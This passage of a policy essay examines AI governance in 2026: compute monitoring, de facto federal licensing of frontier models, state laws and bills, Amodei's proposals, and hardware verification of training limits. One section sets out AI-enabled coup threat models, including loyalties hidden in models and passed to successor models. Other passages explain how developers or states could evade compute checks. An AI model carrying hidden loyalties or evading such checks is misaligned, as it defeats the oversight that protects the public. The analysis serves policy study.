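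Barnett's version has two weaknesses. He concedes that nobody can identify the point of no return in advance, so officials could always claim it was near and a temporary restriction had to continue. He also suggests selling small buyers fewer chips and offering them cloud access instead, which would keep hardware easy to track. Those buyers' computing would then run on a few companies' machines, letting those companies, and any government able to demand their records, see activity that is now private.

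### Whether a monopoly would need less watching

Emery-Xu and colleagues consider a more radical way to limit monitoring. They compare four arrangements for powerful military uses of AI. States could stop the technology from spreading and agree norms for its use, as they did with nuclear weapons, or cap its development and inspect one another, or create a single international organisation that controls the most advanced AI. In the fourth arrangement, one country becomes dominant.

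They think a monopoly would require less invasive monitoring than mutual inspection, though it might weaken national sovereignty. Under a cap, every country may run data centres, so inspectors have to check inside each one that nobody exceeds the limit. Inspectors enforcing a monopoly need only notice a rival project large enough to catch up, which is hard to hide.

Scientists and officials proposed a monopoly on atomic energy in the 1940s, but governments never created one. Emery-Xu and colleagues find no clear case of major powers restricting a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. Nuclear inspections have mostly applied to regional powers, and the great powers have not accepted anything similarly invasive. Barnett cites the START treaties, under which the United States and the Soviet Union inspected each other's nuclear sites despite deep distrust. Those treaties limited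 arsenals both sides already had and didn't require either to give up a technology it hoped would put it ahead.

The case for a monopoly also weakens as dangerous AI takes fewer chips to build. A monopolist can avoid monitoring small clusters only while a dangerous rival would need a large project. Once 142 chips are enough to build something dangerous, the monopolist must either monitor small clusters or rely on being far enough ahead to defend everyone against what others build.

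A monopoly reduces the number of people under surveillance by concentrating power in the organisation that holds the technology. In Acemoglu and Robinson's terms, the state gains enormous capacity with no matching gain for the public. Competing companies can expose one another's failures, sell to a government's critics and challenge an agency in court. A single developer has no competitors to do this, and courts and legislatures could find it very hard to restrain if it controlled the most capable AI. Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that it is too early to say which arrangement is most feasible. For someone whose main fear is despotism, several monitored companies are safer than one unmonitored monopoly, even though inspectors would have more to check.

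## Licensing AI models and the power to block them

Officials can use monitoring to see what an AI developer is doing and licensing to stop it. Under a licensing rule, a company needs an official's permission before it trains or releases a model. No American statute required such permission in early December 2026, but the Trump administration had been deciding who could use the newest models since June.

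### Permission without a statute

In early June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that let the government examine the most advanced models for national security risks for up to 30 days before release. The order described participation as voluntary. Later that month, Anthropic took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline, days after unveiling them, to comply with a directive that barred foreign nationals from using them, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026). The ban covered even foreign staff working in the United States, according to *美国政府对前沿AI模型实施事实上的许可制度* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology news site Huxiu. Export law similarly treats showing sensitive technology to a foreigner as exporting it.

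Two weeks later the government let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol only to customers the administration had approved, and said such a process should not become "the long-term default". Huxiu reports that OpenAI gave its customer list to the Commerce Department, the Treasury and White House offices.

In July two people told CNBC that the administration was choosing which companies could use new models, a decision the developers had previously made (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). A White House official replied that the White House does not approve releases. *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) nevertheless describes power shifting from the technology companies to the government.

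Conner (2026) calls the result a de facto licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*. By mid-October the government had still not published the framework, so outsiders did not know which models it covered or whether it stopped companies from sharing models with other governments.

A company that objects has few legal options. The Commerce Department relied on its export-control powers, and the 2018 export-control law exempts most such decisions from the usual right to challenge an agency in court. The company would probably have to argue that the restriction was unconstitutional. Daniel Bernstein made that argument about the restrictions on his encryption program, but unlike the company, he could read the rules he was challenging.

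### State laws, a pledge and three bills

The state laws are much milder. They require companies to disclose what they do but let them decide whether to release a model. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers who train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and puts the heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a plan for handling catastrophic risks and a report on each new model. They must also tell the state about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, allows 72 hours for reporting an incident. Illinois passed its own transparency law, SB 315, in 2026.

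The heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and xAI and the president of OpenAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, Trump's new name for AI, on 29 September. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), the accord calls for each company to have internal controls, an internal team to check them, an external auditor and an independent board committee. Trump called the accord morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves.

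In December the companies agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline to finish. The companies will only "aim" to have the board committee meet by the January date, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The director of national intelligence chairs the task force that negotiated these dates, which is awkward because the agencies he oversees have their own uses for powerful AI.

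Three bills in Congress go further. All of them would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model, which makes it a true licensing bill. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act contains no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside the companies and make developers liable when their models harm others through unintended actions.

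The SAFE AI Act would also let CAISI, the government's testing centre, require limits on how fast a company's models improve. The commerce secretary's emergency power to halt a model would take effect almost immediately, but most of the act's other measures, including most of the rules meant to guide that power, would start only after 18 months.

| Rule | Who decides on a release | On what test | Appeal | Who is watched |
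|---|---|---|---|---|
| State laws | The developer | Its own published safety plan | Courts rule on fines | Developers |
| Federal practice since June | The administration | Unpublished | No published procedure | Developers and their proposed customers |
| White House accord | The developer | Its own internal standards | Nothing to appeal | Developers |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | The developer, unless the regulator blocks | Evaluation by independent bodies | Federal courts | Developers |
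| MONITOR Act | The regulator | Evaluation by independent bodies | Federal courts | Developers |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | The developer, unless the commerce secretary blocks | Government standards and testing | Federal courts | Developers |

The entries for appeals under the bills assume that the usual law applies, the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, which lets a company ask a federal court to overturn an agency's decision as arbitrary unless Congress has ruled that out. A lawsuit can take years, and the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, so an appeal that restores a licence after a year would be of little use. For appeals to be useful, the law would have to require quick hearings.

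None of the bills would override stronger state laws. The original FRONTIER Act, introduced in July with Republican sponsors, was meant to avoid a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Keeping state laws helps protect liberty, because a president who captured the federal regulator would still face state officials he does not appoint. But it also increases the number of officials who could pressure a developer.

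Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January, but Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, expects the Trump administration to veto any new AI regulation (Stanton 2026: *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). If he is right, the administration will probably keep its unpublished system, which relies on officials' discretion, instead of operating under a licensing law.

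### Amodei's two plans

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants a law that grants a narrower power. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he explains that Anthropic had previously backed only transparency laws, because rules written before the dangers were clear might have created useless paperwork and missed the real risks. He now compares advanced models to aircraft, which the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify before they carry passengers.

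Under his plan, a qualified outside body would test each large model for four risks: hacking, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated AI research that could worsen the other three. The government could block a model that posed an unacceptable risk, but only on those four grounds and with protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. Limiting the grounds matters because officials sometimes object to AI models for other reasons. In July 2025, Trump ordered federal agencies not to buy models he considered "woke". If a licensing law let officials consider ideology, they could block such models for everyone.

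Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a summary of the company's own proposal, limits the rules to models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations by companies that earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. As training gets cheaper, more developers will pass the compute threshold, but few will earn or spend enough to be supervised. However, a small company could build something dangerous without ever having to test it.

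Developers would also have to publish a risk report at least every six months, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. A rating and assignment system would stop them from choosing the most lenient evaluator. The White House accord has no such protection, and each company hires its own auditor.

By November Amodei wanted more. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes legislation built on five principles:

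- Companies would assess the risks whenever they begin training a new frontier model or start using one internally, and would have to disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies or outside bodies they license would test the models, and the government could block a dangerous one.
- Independent evaluators would work inside each company with roughly the same access as employees.
- A "speed limit" would prevent AI from improving itself without human involvement, perhaps through a waiting period before a much stronger model could help to build its successor.
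- The law would moderate how fast AI capabilities advance across the whole industry.

The November plan gives the state considerably more power than the one in June. It would let the government block a model's training and internal use as well as its deployment, which was all the June plan covered. The list of risks is also longer, and Stanton quotes Amodei as including "other key national security risks", a phrase that could cover almost anything a president dislikes. Amodei does ask for "a well-defined administrative process" to prevent arbitrary and secret decisions, but a fair process cannot do much if the grounds for refusal are that broad.

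Even the four risks restrict officials less than they seem to. Almost any very capable model can speed up AI research, so a hostile official could cite that risk against nearly all of them. A usable law would have to define how much acceleration is too much, and a judge would have to be able to check the measurement.

### How a licence can become a means of pressure

An official who controls a licence can influence its holder without refusing it, because the holder knows that renewal depends on the official's goodwill and may try to stay in favour. American broadcasting, which requires government licences, is an example.

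In September 1972, while *The Washington Post* was investigating the Watergate burglary, President Nixon told his aides on tape that the paper would have "damnable" problems renewing its television stations' licences. A group of people including Nixon associates then challenged the licences of its two Florida stations. The company kept both licences, but its share price fell by more than half over the following months. In September 2025 the head of the Federal Communications Commission threatened broadcasters over remarks by the comedian Jimmy Kimmel, and ABC took his show off the air for several days, although the commission had not revoked any licences.

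Regulators of other industries have faced similar accusations. In 2018 the head of New York's Department of Financial Services urged banks and insurers to reconsider their business with the National Rifle Association, a gun-rights group. The Supreme Court ruled unanimously in 2024 that, if the group's account was true, she had unlawfully coerced those companies in order to punish the group's speech. The same department will house the office that supervises AI developers under the RAISE Act.

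Aviation is a more encouraging case, since the United States has certified aircraft for about a century without becoming despotic. Even there, Trump threatened in January 2026 to withdraw the certification of Canadian-made aircraft because Canada had not certified some American jets. Unlike aircraft, chatbots answer millions of questions about politics, which gives officials a reason to care about the answers, much as they care about the news.

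Favouritism is hard to prove when officials do not publish their criteria. Huxiu attributes the different treatment of OpenAI and Anthropic to their attitudes, because OpenAI accepted the government's authority over access while Anthropic insisted on a veto over some uses of its models. That may be right, but officials may instead have considered Anthropic's Mythos model more dangerous, because the company had warned that the model was unusually good at finding software flaws. Published criteria would let a court or a newspaper distinguish between these explanations.

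### Anthropic and the defence department

The government's dispute with Anthropic began before the June directive. The defence department had used Claude since 2025 under a contract worth up to $200 million. Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that select and attack targets without human control. In early 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded the right to use the company's models for any lawful purpose. He threatened to declare Anthropic a risk to the military's supply chain, a label meant for suppliers that an enemy might use for sabotage, or to invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry.

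Anthropic still refused. On 27 February Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced the supply-chain label. Within hours OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department.

The department said that it did not intend to use AI for either purpose. It also made the serious argument that an elected government, not a company, should decide what its armed forces may lawfully do. The weakness of this position is that lawful use could still include surveillance. Agencies already buy personal data without a warrant, and AI could combine it into a detailed picture of almost anyone, as Amodei pointed out when he refused.

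The government had relied on two statutes, so Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. On 26 March Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco suspended the president's order and one version of the label. She found that the government had probably punished Anthropic for criticising it in public, which the First Amendment forbids. On 8 April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend the other version while it considered the case. It gave more weight to the military's control over its suppliers than to Anthropic's financial losses. In late June Huxiu still counted the label among Washington's ways of controlling AI companies.

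The courts could therefore act within weeks, but they did not fully protect the company. Competition did not protect the principle either, because the state needed only one willing supplier. The dispute also took place without a licensing law. Anthropic could afford to lose a $200 million contract because it had other customers. If the government could also have blocked the company from selling its next model to anyone, refusing would have put the whole company at risk.

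A licensing law could reduce this danger by forbidding officials to consider whether a company sells to the government. That ban would be harder to enforce than to write, because an official who wanted revenge could cite a safety concern instead.

### AI-enabled coups

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar for the research organisation Forethought, describes a more extreme danger. Anyone seizing power has always needed many people to cooperate, and soldiers or officials who refuse can stop a coup. AI that replaced them would remove that check. Amodei makes a similar argument about drones, which might obey an unlawful order that trained soldiers would question.

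Davidson and his colleagues identify three ways a few people could use AI to seize power. Leaders could build AI workforces that are openly loyal to them and not to the law. Someone could train a hidden loyalty into a model, and that model might pass it on to later models it helps build. Or a few people could have exclusive access to AI that is much better than everyone else's at hacking, planning or designing weapons.

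Licensing can make exclusive access more likely. Until a model is approved, the public cannot use it, but its developer can, and perhaps so can the officials who test it. An intelligence agency that examined a new model's hacking ability would also learn how to use that ability. A 30-day waiting period gives these insiders a short advantage, but an open-ended one could let them keep a capability to themselves indefinitely.

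But a government that never looks inside AI companies cannot find hidden loyalties, which a company's own executives might have put there. Davidson and his colleagues therefore recommend audits, as well as sharing powerful systems more widely among bodies that can check one another. Amodei's embedded evaluators could do some of the auditing. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place in banks, and suggests that they examine how a company trains its models as well as the finished models.

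Nobody has carried out an AI-enabled coup, so this argument rests on reasoning and the history of ordinary coups. Its first step, that rulers depend on people who might refuse orders, has good support. One piece of evidence is the finding that Chinese police departments hired fewer officers after buying facial recognition. How soon AI could replace enough of those people is much less certain.

### Objections to licensing

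Jeremy Howard, an Australian AI researcher, made an influential early case against licensing in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023). He argued that a model is a general-purpose tool, like a computer, so nobody can guarantee that it will never cause harm. If AI became as powerful as its critics feared, restricting it would give an enormous advantage to the few companies and governments that kept full access, and others would fight to seize it. He preferred openness, with rules on how people use models rather than on who may build them.

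Much of Howard's argument has held up. The small circle of approved users he feared emerged in the summer of 2026. But enforcing rules on everyone who downloads a model would take far more surveillance than licensing a handful of developers. His approach is therefore safest for liberty when society can tolerate some misuse or block it elsewhere, such as at the email provider or the DNA supplier.

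David Sacks, an investor who co-leads Trump's council of technology advisers, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of a strategy of "regulatory capture", in which an industry shapes the rules for its own advantage. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that regulation usually works this way. If testing a model cost $20 million, a company with revenue of $50 billion would spend 0.04% of its revenue on testing, while one with revenue of $100 million would spend 20%.

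Anthropic's revenue threshold would exempt the smaller company, which answers the simplest version of the charge. There is better evidence for a subtler version, that Anthropic was asking for strict rules in public and lenient ones in private. In October 2026 *Politico* published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating among legislators. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it might make a dangerous release harder to prevent.

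That is still capture, but it differs from what Sacks described, because lenient federal rules would help all the large developers and would not necessarily hurt small ones. The later bills are stronger than Anthropic's draft, so the company does not control the outcome. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that Amodei's November plan was received coolly outside Anthropic, which is also hard to reconcile with a successful capture of Washington.

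Capture can also happen after a law passes. The FAA, which Amodei takes as his model for AI regulation, let Boeing employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX. Two of the planes crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. AI regulators will face the same temptation to delegate, since most people who understand the newest models work for the companies that make them. Stanton quotes Cohen's request for "AI expertise that is not owned by AI companies". Government evaluators, as in the SAFE AI Act, would be more independent of the developers than auditors paid by the developers, but more exposed to pressure from the president.

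Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, has proposed a compromise, summarised by Huxiu, in which the government would certify private auditors. A company that passed an audit would gain protection from some lawsuits and the right to sell to the government. A company that hadn't passed could still release its model, but at greater legal risk. This would remove the threat of an outright ban, though officials could still use government contracts to reward their friends. The scheme would also do little to stop a reckless company willing to face the lawsuits.

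### Surveillance or concentrated power

Licensing puts very few people under surveillance. Six companies signed the White House accord, while Section 702 had about 350,000 targets in 2025. The main exception is the practice of sending the government lists of proposed customers, which the bills could work without. Evaluators inside a company might also see users' conversations, so a law would have to restrict what they can read and pass on.

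The larger danger is that licensing concentrates power in the officials who grant permission and the companies that receive it, which calls for different remedies than surveillance does. Warrants and limits on data collection would not have helped Anthropic in February, when the government already knew everything relevant about the company and openly punished it. Strict secrecy can even make favouritism worse. A regulator may have good reason to keep a model's weaknesses confidential, but if it also hides the reasons for its decisions, nobody can compare how it treats different companies.

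Power over licences is safer when officials must apply published tests, give reasons and meet deadlines, and when somebody outside the president's control can quickly reverse their decisions. All three bills would leave the decision in the Commerce Department, whose secretary the president can dismiss at any time. They would give the present power a legal basis but would not move it to a more independent body.

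Under the MONITOR Act, a regulator could stop a model by not answering. Under a power to block, the model goes ahead unless the government acts, and the government must then defend its reasons. The power to block is usually enough for closed models, which a developer can withdraw after release, but blocking an open-weight model after release achieves nothing. The case for requiring permission in advance is strongest for open-weight models with a dangerous ability that officials can name and test, and weak for the rest.

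## Limits on the monitor: technical and legal designs

To enforce a limit on AI training, or decide whether to block a model, officials must find out what a company has done. An ordinary inspection gives them access to the company's records, including trade secrets and information they could use for other purposes. Engineers have designed ways to give officials only the answer they need. Lawyers and legislators have tried to stop officials from acting alone or in secret.

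### Structured transparency

*Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020) sets out a general theory of the structured transparency that Bostrom sketched. It defines a system as having structured transparency to the extent that the system enforces agreed standards about who can learn what, when they can learn it and what they can do with it. Secret ballots work this way, as do bomb-sniffing dogs, which can indicate that a bag is safe without revealing its contents.

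Most inspections fall short of this standard. Anyone who receives a copy of some information can reuse it. Facts are also often recorded together, so a customer who proves her age with a driving licence reveals everything else on the card. An auditor who examines sensitive records can also misuse them, so someone has to oversee the auditor.

Trask and colleagues divide the solution into five parts, which they explain using the example of a letter. The last column of the table shows how the parts apply to an inspector checking whether a training run stayed below a legal limit.

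| Part | What it guarantees | In a letter | In a check on a training run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input privacy | Those who handle the information cannot read it | The envelope | The inspector never sees the data or the model |
| Output privacy | The result does not reveal anything else | The writer leaves out sensitive details | The inspector learns "below the limit" and not the exact amount |
| Input verification | The information comes from the right source | The signature | Each chip's count of operations carries a signature |
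| Output verification | Nobody tampered with the process | The wax seal | The inspector can confirm that the agreed program did the adding |
| Flow governance | Nobody can change the arrangement without authority | A safe whose combination only the recipient knows | Several parties must agree before anyone changes the limit or the question |

### Proving that a run stayed below a limit

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes hardware that could carry out such a check. Each AI chip would be sealed in a tamper-proof enclosure with a small "guarantee processor" that all data and instructions would pass through. If anyone tried to open the enclosure, a sensor would trigger deletion of the secret keys inside.

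Suppose the limit is 10²⁶ operations and a developer spreads a training run over three groups of chips. The guarantee processors count the operations and attach a signed receipt to each intermediate result. According to the receipts, the groups performed 3 × 10²⁵, 2.5 × 10²⁵ and 2 × 10²⁵ operations. A guarantee processor adds these to get 7.5 × 10²⁵, compares the total with the limit and releases one signed statement that training the model took fewer than 10²⁶ operations. The inspector checks the signature and never receives the training data, the weights or the exact total.

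If the inspector can keep changing the limit, each yes-or-no answer can halve the range of possible totals, and ten well-chosen questions would reveal the total to within about 10²³ operations. Encryption does not prevent this, so the parties have to fix the limit in advance.

The statement also covers only one model, and the developer might have trained another in secret. To rule that out, the developer would show that its receipts, including those for certified idle time, account for the full capacity of its chips. If a data centre can do 10²⁶ operations in 90 days and the receipts cover only 90 per cent of that, the missing tenth is enough to train a model at the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵.

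The accounts would have to become more exact over time. American regulators once tolerated a discrepancy of 0.5 per cent at plutonium plants. In this data centre the same margin would be 5 × 10²³ operations. If the compute needed for a given ability halves every eight months, in five years that many operations would be almost enough to train a model as capable as one that takes 10²⁶ operations today.

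A developer could also cheat without breaking the hardware by training ten specialised models with 9 × 10²⁵ operations each and routing every question to the right one. Each model would pass the check, although together they took nine times the limit. Petrie and colleagues expect such a system to be less capable than a single model of the same total size. They suggest that regulators could also review basic facts about each training run and look for many similar ones. This would help, but it would sacrifice some privacy by giving regulators more information.

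### What engineers have built

Some of the technology needed to limit a monitor exists. Nvidia, Google and Huawei have built or announced versions of "confidential computing", which lets several parties share encrypted data that only an agreed program can use. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) reports that the UK AI Security Institute has used it in a pilot with Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined to run confidential safety tests. Petrie and colleagues describe a prototype of this kind that hid the model from the testers and the test questions from the developer.

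Those tests took place between parties that wanted them to succeed. A government determined to cheat would attack the chip, and Baker and colleagues expect that current versions would not withstand the attack. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke a certified Intel security module. Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's comparable technologies in 2024. Makers often cannot fix a hardware flaw after selling the chip, and replacing four million Nvidia H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

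The complete guarantee processor exists only as a design. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, consider several ways to build one, including new chips, additions to existing chips and changes to the chips' built-in software. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) calls the modules conceptual. In 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published Plan A, a proposal for the United States and China to regulate AI jointly. The plan assumes that its verification technology would take one to two years to develop (*AI Futures Project Releases Plan A*, 2026). *5 Plan A Scenarios*, a commentary on the proposal, notes that chips with these built-in controls "don't exist today" and that nobody has a good solution for the chips already in use.

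A simpler control is a "fixed set", in which a chip can exchange data quickly only with a limited group of other chips. An owner could use the group for ordinary work but could not easily combine many groups for a giant training run. Nobody would need to watch the owner or issue permits, which makes this control much harder to abuse. However, it would be less useful if developers learned to train large models across slow connections.

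### Six layers of checks

Baker and colleagues consider how rival states could check one another if none of these devices were fully reliable. Their scheme covers only operations that use thousands of AI chips for several months. States would have to confirm that companies had declared their work truthfully, that the declared work followed the rules, and that nobody was doing undeclared work in known or hidden data centres. The table lists six ways to do this.

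| Layer | How it works | Readiness | How a state could still cheat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips sign records of what they ran | Some features exist but are probably hackable | Break the chip, or plant a flaw during manufacture |
| Network taps | Devices log samples of the data passing between chips | Needs suitable devices and methods of analysis | Disguise a forbidden job as a declared one |
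| Sensors and repeated calculations | Power meters estimate total work, and trusted chips redo random parts of it | Needs research and trusted computers | Fake results that pass the repeat test |
| Whistleblowers | Staff report violations through protected channels | Nearly ready | Use a few loyal people |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Nearly ready | Train staff to lie |
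| National intelligence | Spies and intercepted communications reveal violations | In use | Hide the project from spies |

Cheats will choose the method least likely to be detected. If inspectors have a 95 per cent chance of detecting a false declaration but only a 40 per cent chance of finding a hidden data centre, the scheme is only 40 per cent reliable. A second, independent method of finding hidden sites that also works 40 per cent of the time would raise the figure to 64 per cent. The gain is smaller if one trick defeats both methods.

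The layers that protect privacy best are the least developed. The three that states could use soonest all concern people, so a treaty that governments signed in a hurry would rely more on informants and spies than one they had prepared for. Intelligence agencies are especially hard for outsiders to check, and Baker and colleagues warn that governments could abuse better lie detectors if engineers develop them for interviews. People who fear surveillance therefore have a good reason to support research now on the devices that protect privacy.

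Because the devices could also be used to spy, Baker and colleagues suggest that both sides agree on a simple, open design, take apart a random sample and keep the devices off the internet. For heavier analysis, the inspecting state could supply and operate a small group of computers in a room that the inspected state guards. The inspected state would search people as they left and allow out only a small, agreed amount of information.

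Even perfect verification would not give a state a reason to keep its promise. Petrie and colleagues model the choice between keeping an agreement and cheating, and a rough calculation comes close to their result. Suppose a state values the present balance of power at 1, winning an AI race at 1.5, and losing or a catastrophe at 0. If racing carries a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe and the state otherwise has a 75 per cent chance of winning, cheating is worth 0.9 × 0.75 × 1.5, or about 1.01. That is barely more than the value of 1 it gets by complying, so a slightly greater fear of catastrophe would keep it in the agreement.

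Those numbers can change with a new leader or a technical breakthrough. Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* makes this objection to Plan A and adds that the parties would still have to trust the inspectors, the monitoring equipment and the bodies that settle disputes. *Five Counterintuitive Insights from Plan A*, by one of the plan's authors, rates a breakdown of the deal as a bigger risk than secret projects.

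The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American defence think tank, argues that treating AI like a weapon that states can count and cap is a category error, because AI is a general-purpose technology and states compete over the chips, factories and talent behind it. It also argues that China gains by slowing others while it catches up. These are strong reasons to doubt that a treaty is near, but they matter less for the devices themselves, which a single country could use to make its own regulation less intrusive.

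### Buterin's pause

Vitalik Buterin (2025), in *d/acc*, proposes a control that needs almost no information about how anyone uses AI. Industrial AI hardware would contain a security chip that shut it down unless it received three signatures each week from major international bodies, at least one of them without military ties. Consumer devices would be exempt. Each week's signatures would work on all the industrial hardware, so the signers could not stop one company's machines without stopping everyone's.

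Buterin wants the world to be able to cut its available compute by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two if AI close to superintelligence began to risk catastrophe. He would prefer to rely on legal liability and would add the compute cut only if convinced that liability was too weak. He calls both measures temporary, because a task that needs a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop in five years.

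Under the all-or-nothing rule, an official could not threaten the computers of a single newspaper or AI company the way Nixon could use licences to threaten individual broadcasters. Expiring permits for individual chips, which Petrie and colleagues also discuss, bring that danger back. Expiry makes a remote off switch reliable, because an owner could block a signal to stop but could not forge a renewal.

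Plan A takes a third approach. According to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, a sympathetic essay, either the United States or China would eventually be able to stop the chips in registered data centres at any time, and cruder kill switches would be used until the technology was ready. Other countries would have reason to worry about relying on such chips. *How the US and China Can Step Back*, in Tech Policy Press, already refers to the surprise revelation of "an effective kill switch for US AI".

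Buterin's idea is an untested sketch in an essay. Owners could try to disable the security chip, and machines built before the rule would not contain one. The most dangerous form of cheating would be for a government to make unlocked chips for its own army and then help to pause everyone else. Buterin suggests random inspections, but inspectors would need to know where the chips were and to visit the factories. Enforcing the pause would therefore require a register of chips, even though the signers would not need one.

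### Legal limits on officials

Several proposals require more than one keyholder. As with Clipper, this protects people only if the keyholders are independent of one another. Requiring their agreement protects liberty when officials need it to open a customer's records or shut down a company, but can endanger liberty when the customer needs it to keep operating. If three governments must all sign a chip's licence, for example, any one of them can shut down its owner by refusing to sign. If one signature is enough, an owner whom one government dislikes can go to another, but a reckless developer can do the same.

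When a sunset clause in a law expires, officials lose a power, but when a chip's licence expires, the owner loses the use of the chip. The table shows what happens under different rules if officials do nothing.

| Rule | Result if officials do nothing |
|---|---|
| Sunset clause | The power lapses |
| Power to block a model | The company goes ahead |
| Licence required before release | The company waits |
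| Expiring chip licence | The chip stops or returns to a basic set of uses |
| Buterin's weekly signatures | All covered hardware stops |

Petrie and colleagues suggest a "bill of rights" for chips, a set of uses that would remain available after a licence expired. It could cover small clusters and programs that officials had already approved as safe. An issuer that refused to renew a licence could then stop a company from training a large model but not from running its ordinary software. However, these permissions would be hard to withdraw, so a mistake in them might be permanent.

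Court approval works better for licensing, where the company can argue its own case, than for secret requests for a customer's records, where the court would have to appoint someone to argue for the customer. Published counts of how often officials obtain data would help outsiders notice when officials' practices changed, provided the counts covered every method, including purchases.

Hardware could make some of those counts more reliable. Buterin mentions that a device could require proof that the weekly signatures had appeared on a public blockchain, a shared record that is very hard to alter. A similar rule for individual licences would make a secret licence useless. It would not reveal secret refusals, so officials would also have to publish applications and how long they took to answer them.

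### Amodei's civil-liberties proposals

Amodei proposes to ban government agencies from buying Americans' data in bulk from private companies for domestic surveillance and law enforcement. The ban needs no new technology, and of the proposals here it has the clearest evidence behind it, since agencies have admitted such purchases. The law would also have to cover data that companies hand over for free, or agencies could easily avoid it.

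He also proposes that any person or organisation facing adverse government action, such as prosecution or a regulatory penalty, should have access to AI at least as capable as what the government may use in that action. He suggests adding this right to administrative law, due process or the constitutional right to a lawyer. A small company accused of breaking a compute limit could then examine the government's technical evidence without paying for a team of experts.

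The right would conflict with licensing if the government used a model it considered too dangerous to release. The government would have to let the accused use that model under supervision or use a weaker one itself. The right would also begin late. If officials used their best AI to choose whom to investigate, most of the people it examined would never face formal action and so would never receive help. Even with the same model, the accused would not be equal to a government that also had its own files and a thousand times the computing budget.

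Amodei would also ban fully autonomous weapons at home and require courts, legislators and senior officers to oversee those used abroad. A judge or legal panel might hold an off switch, or developers might train the systems to respond to legitimate authority. These safeguards are meant to replace the check that soldiers provide when they refuse unlawful orders. Training is the weaker safeguard, because a government that controlled the systems could retrain them.

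### When a later government inherits the controls

The guarantee processor could be used for more than verifying the size of a training run. Petrie and colleagues discuss proving that a developer used only approved data, or trained a model to follow a particular written set of principles. Such proofs could help exclude dangerous biological data, but a later government could demand proof that a model had never learned from banned books, or that it followed officially approved opinions. These proofs could enforce censorship even if they protected everyone's privacy perfectly. Trask and colleagues make the same point when they call their tools "morally agnostic".

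The original design for these processors tried to prevent this by limiting future rules as well as present ones. No update could have required a chip to report to the authorities. Petrie and colleagues judged this infeasible, at least in early versions. Engineers would have to define precisely which updates to forbid and write permanent software without mistakes. Even then, the people who control the rules might not agree to limits on their own power.

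They therefore think the best way to protect privacy is hardware that can verify claims but cannot enforce rules or force updates. They argue that this gives states no new coercive power, since a determined state can already conduct comprehensive surveillance. That understates the risk, because a government could order companies to supply the proofs, and cheap, reliable proofs would make such orders easier to enforce. But a later government could not use verification-only hardware to switch off a company's computers, which is a large improvement.

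Astral Codex Ten replies to fears of a surveillance state by comparing Plan A's rules with those for medicines such as Xanax, under which factories and pharmacies register and accept inspections. It points out that in January 2026 the Trump administration required some chip sellers to check their customers and their customers' customers, with little public protest. The comparison is fair for registers and inspections but does not cover the kill switch, since a drug regulator cannot disable pills after a patient has taken them home.

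The essay also concedes that a less idealistic government could adopt only the parts of Plan A that concentrate power. Plan A would ban the training of new open-weight models after 2030 and, in exchange, make companies publish the research behind their models so that others could build comparable ones. A government could pass the ban and drop the duty to publish. A law could make this harder by stating that the ban ends if the duty to publish ends, though a legislature could still amend both.

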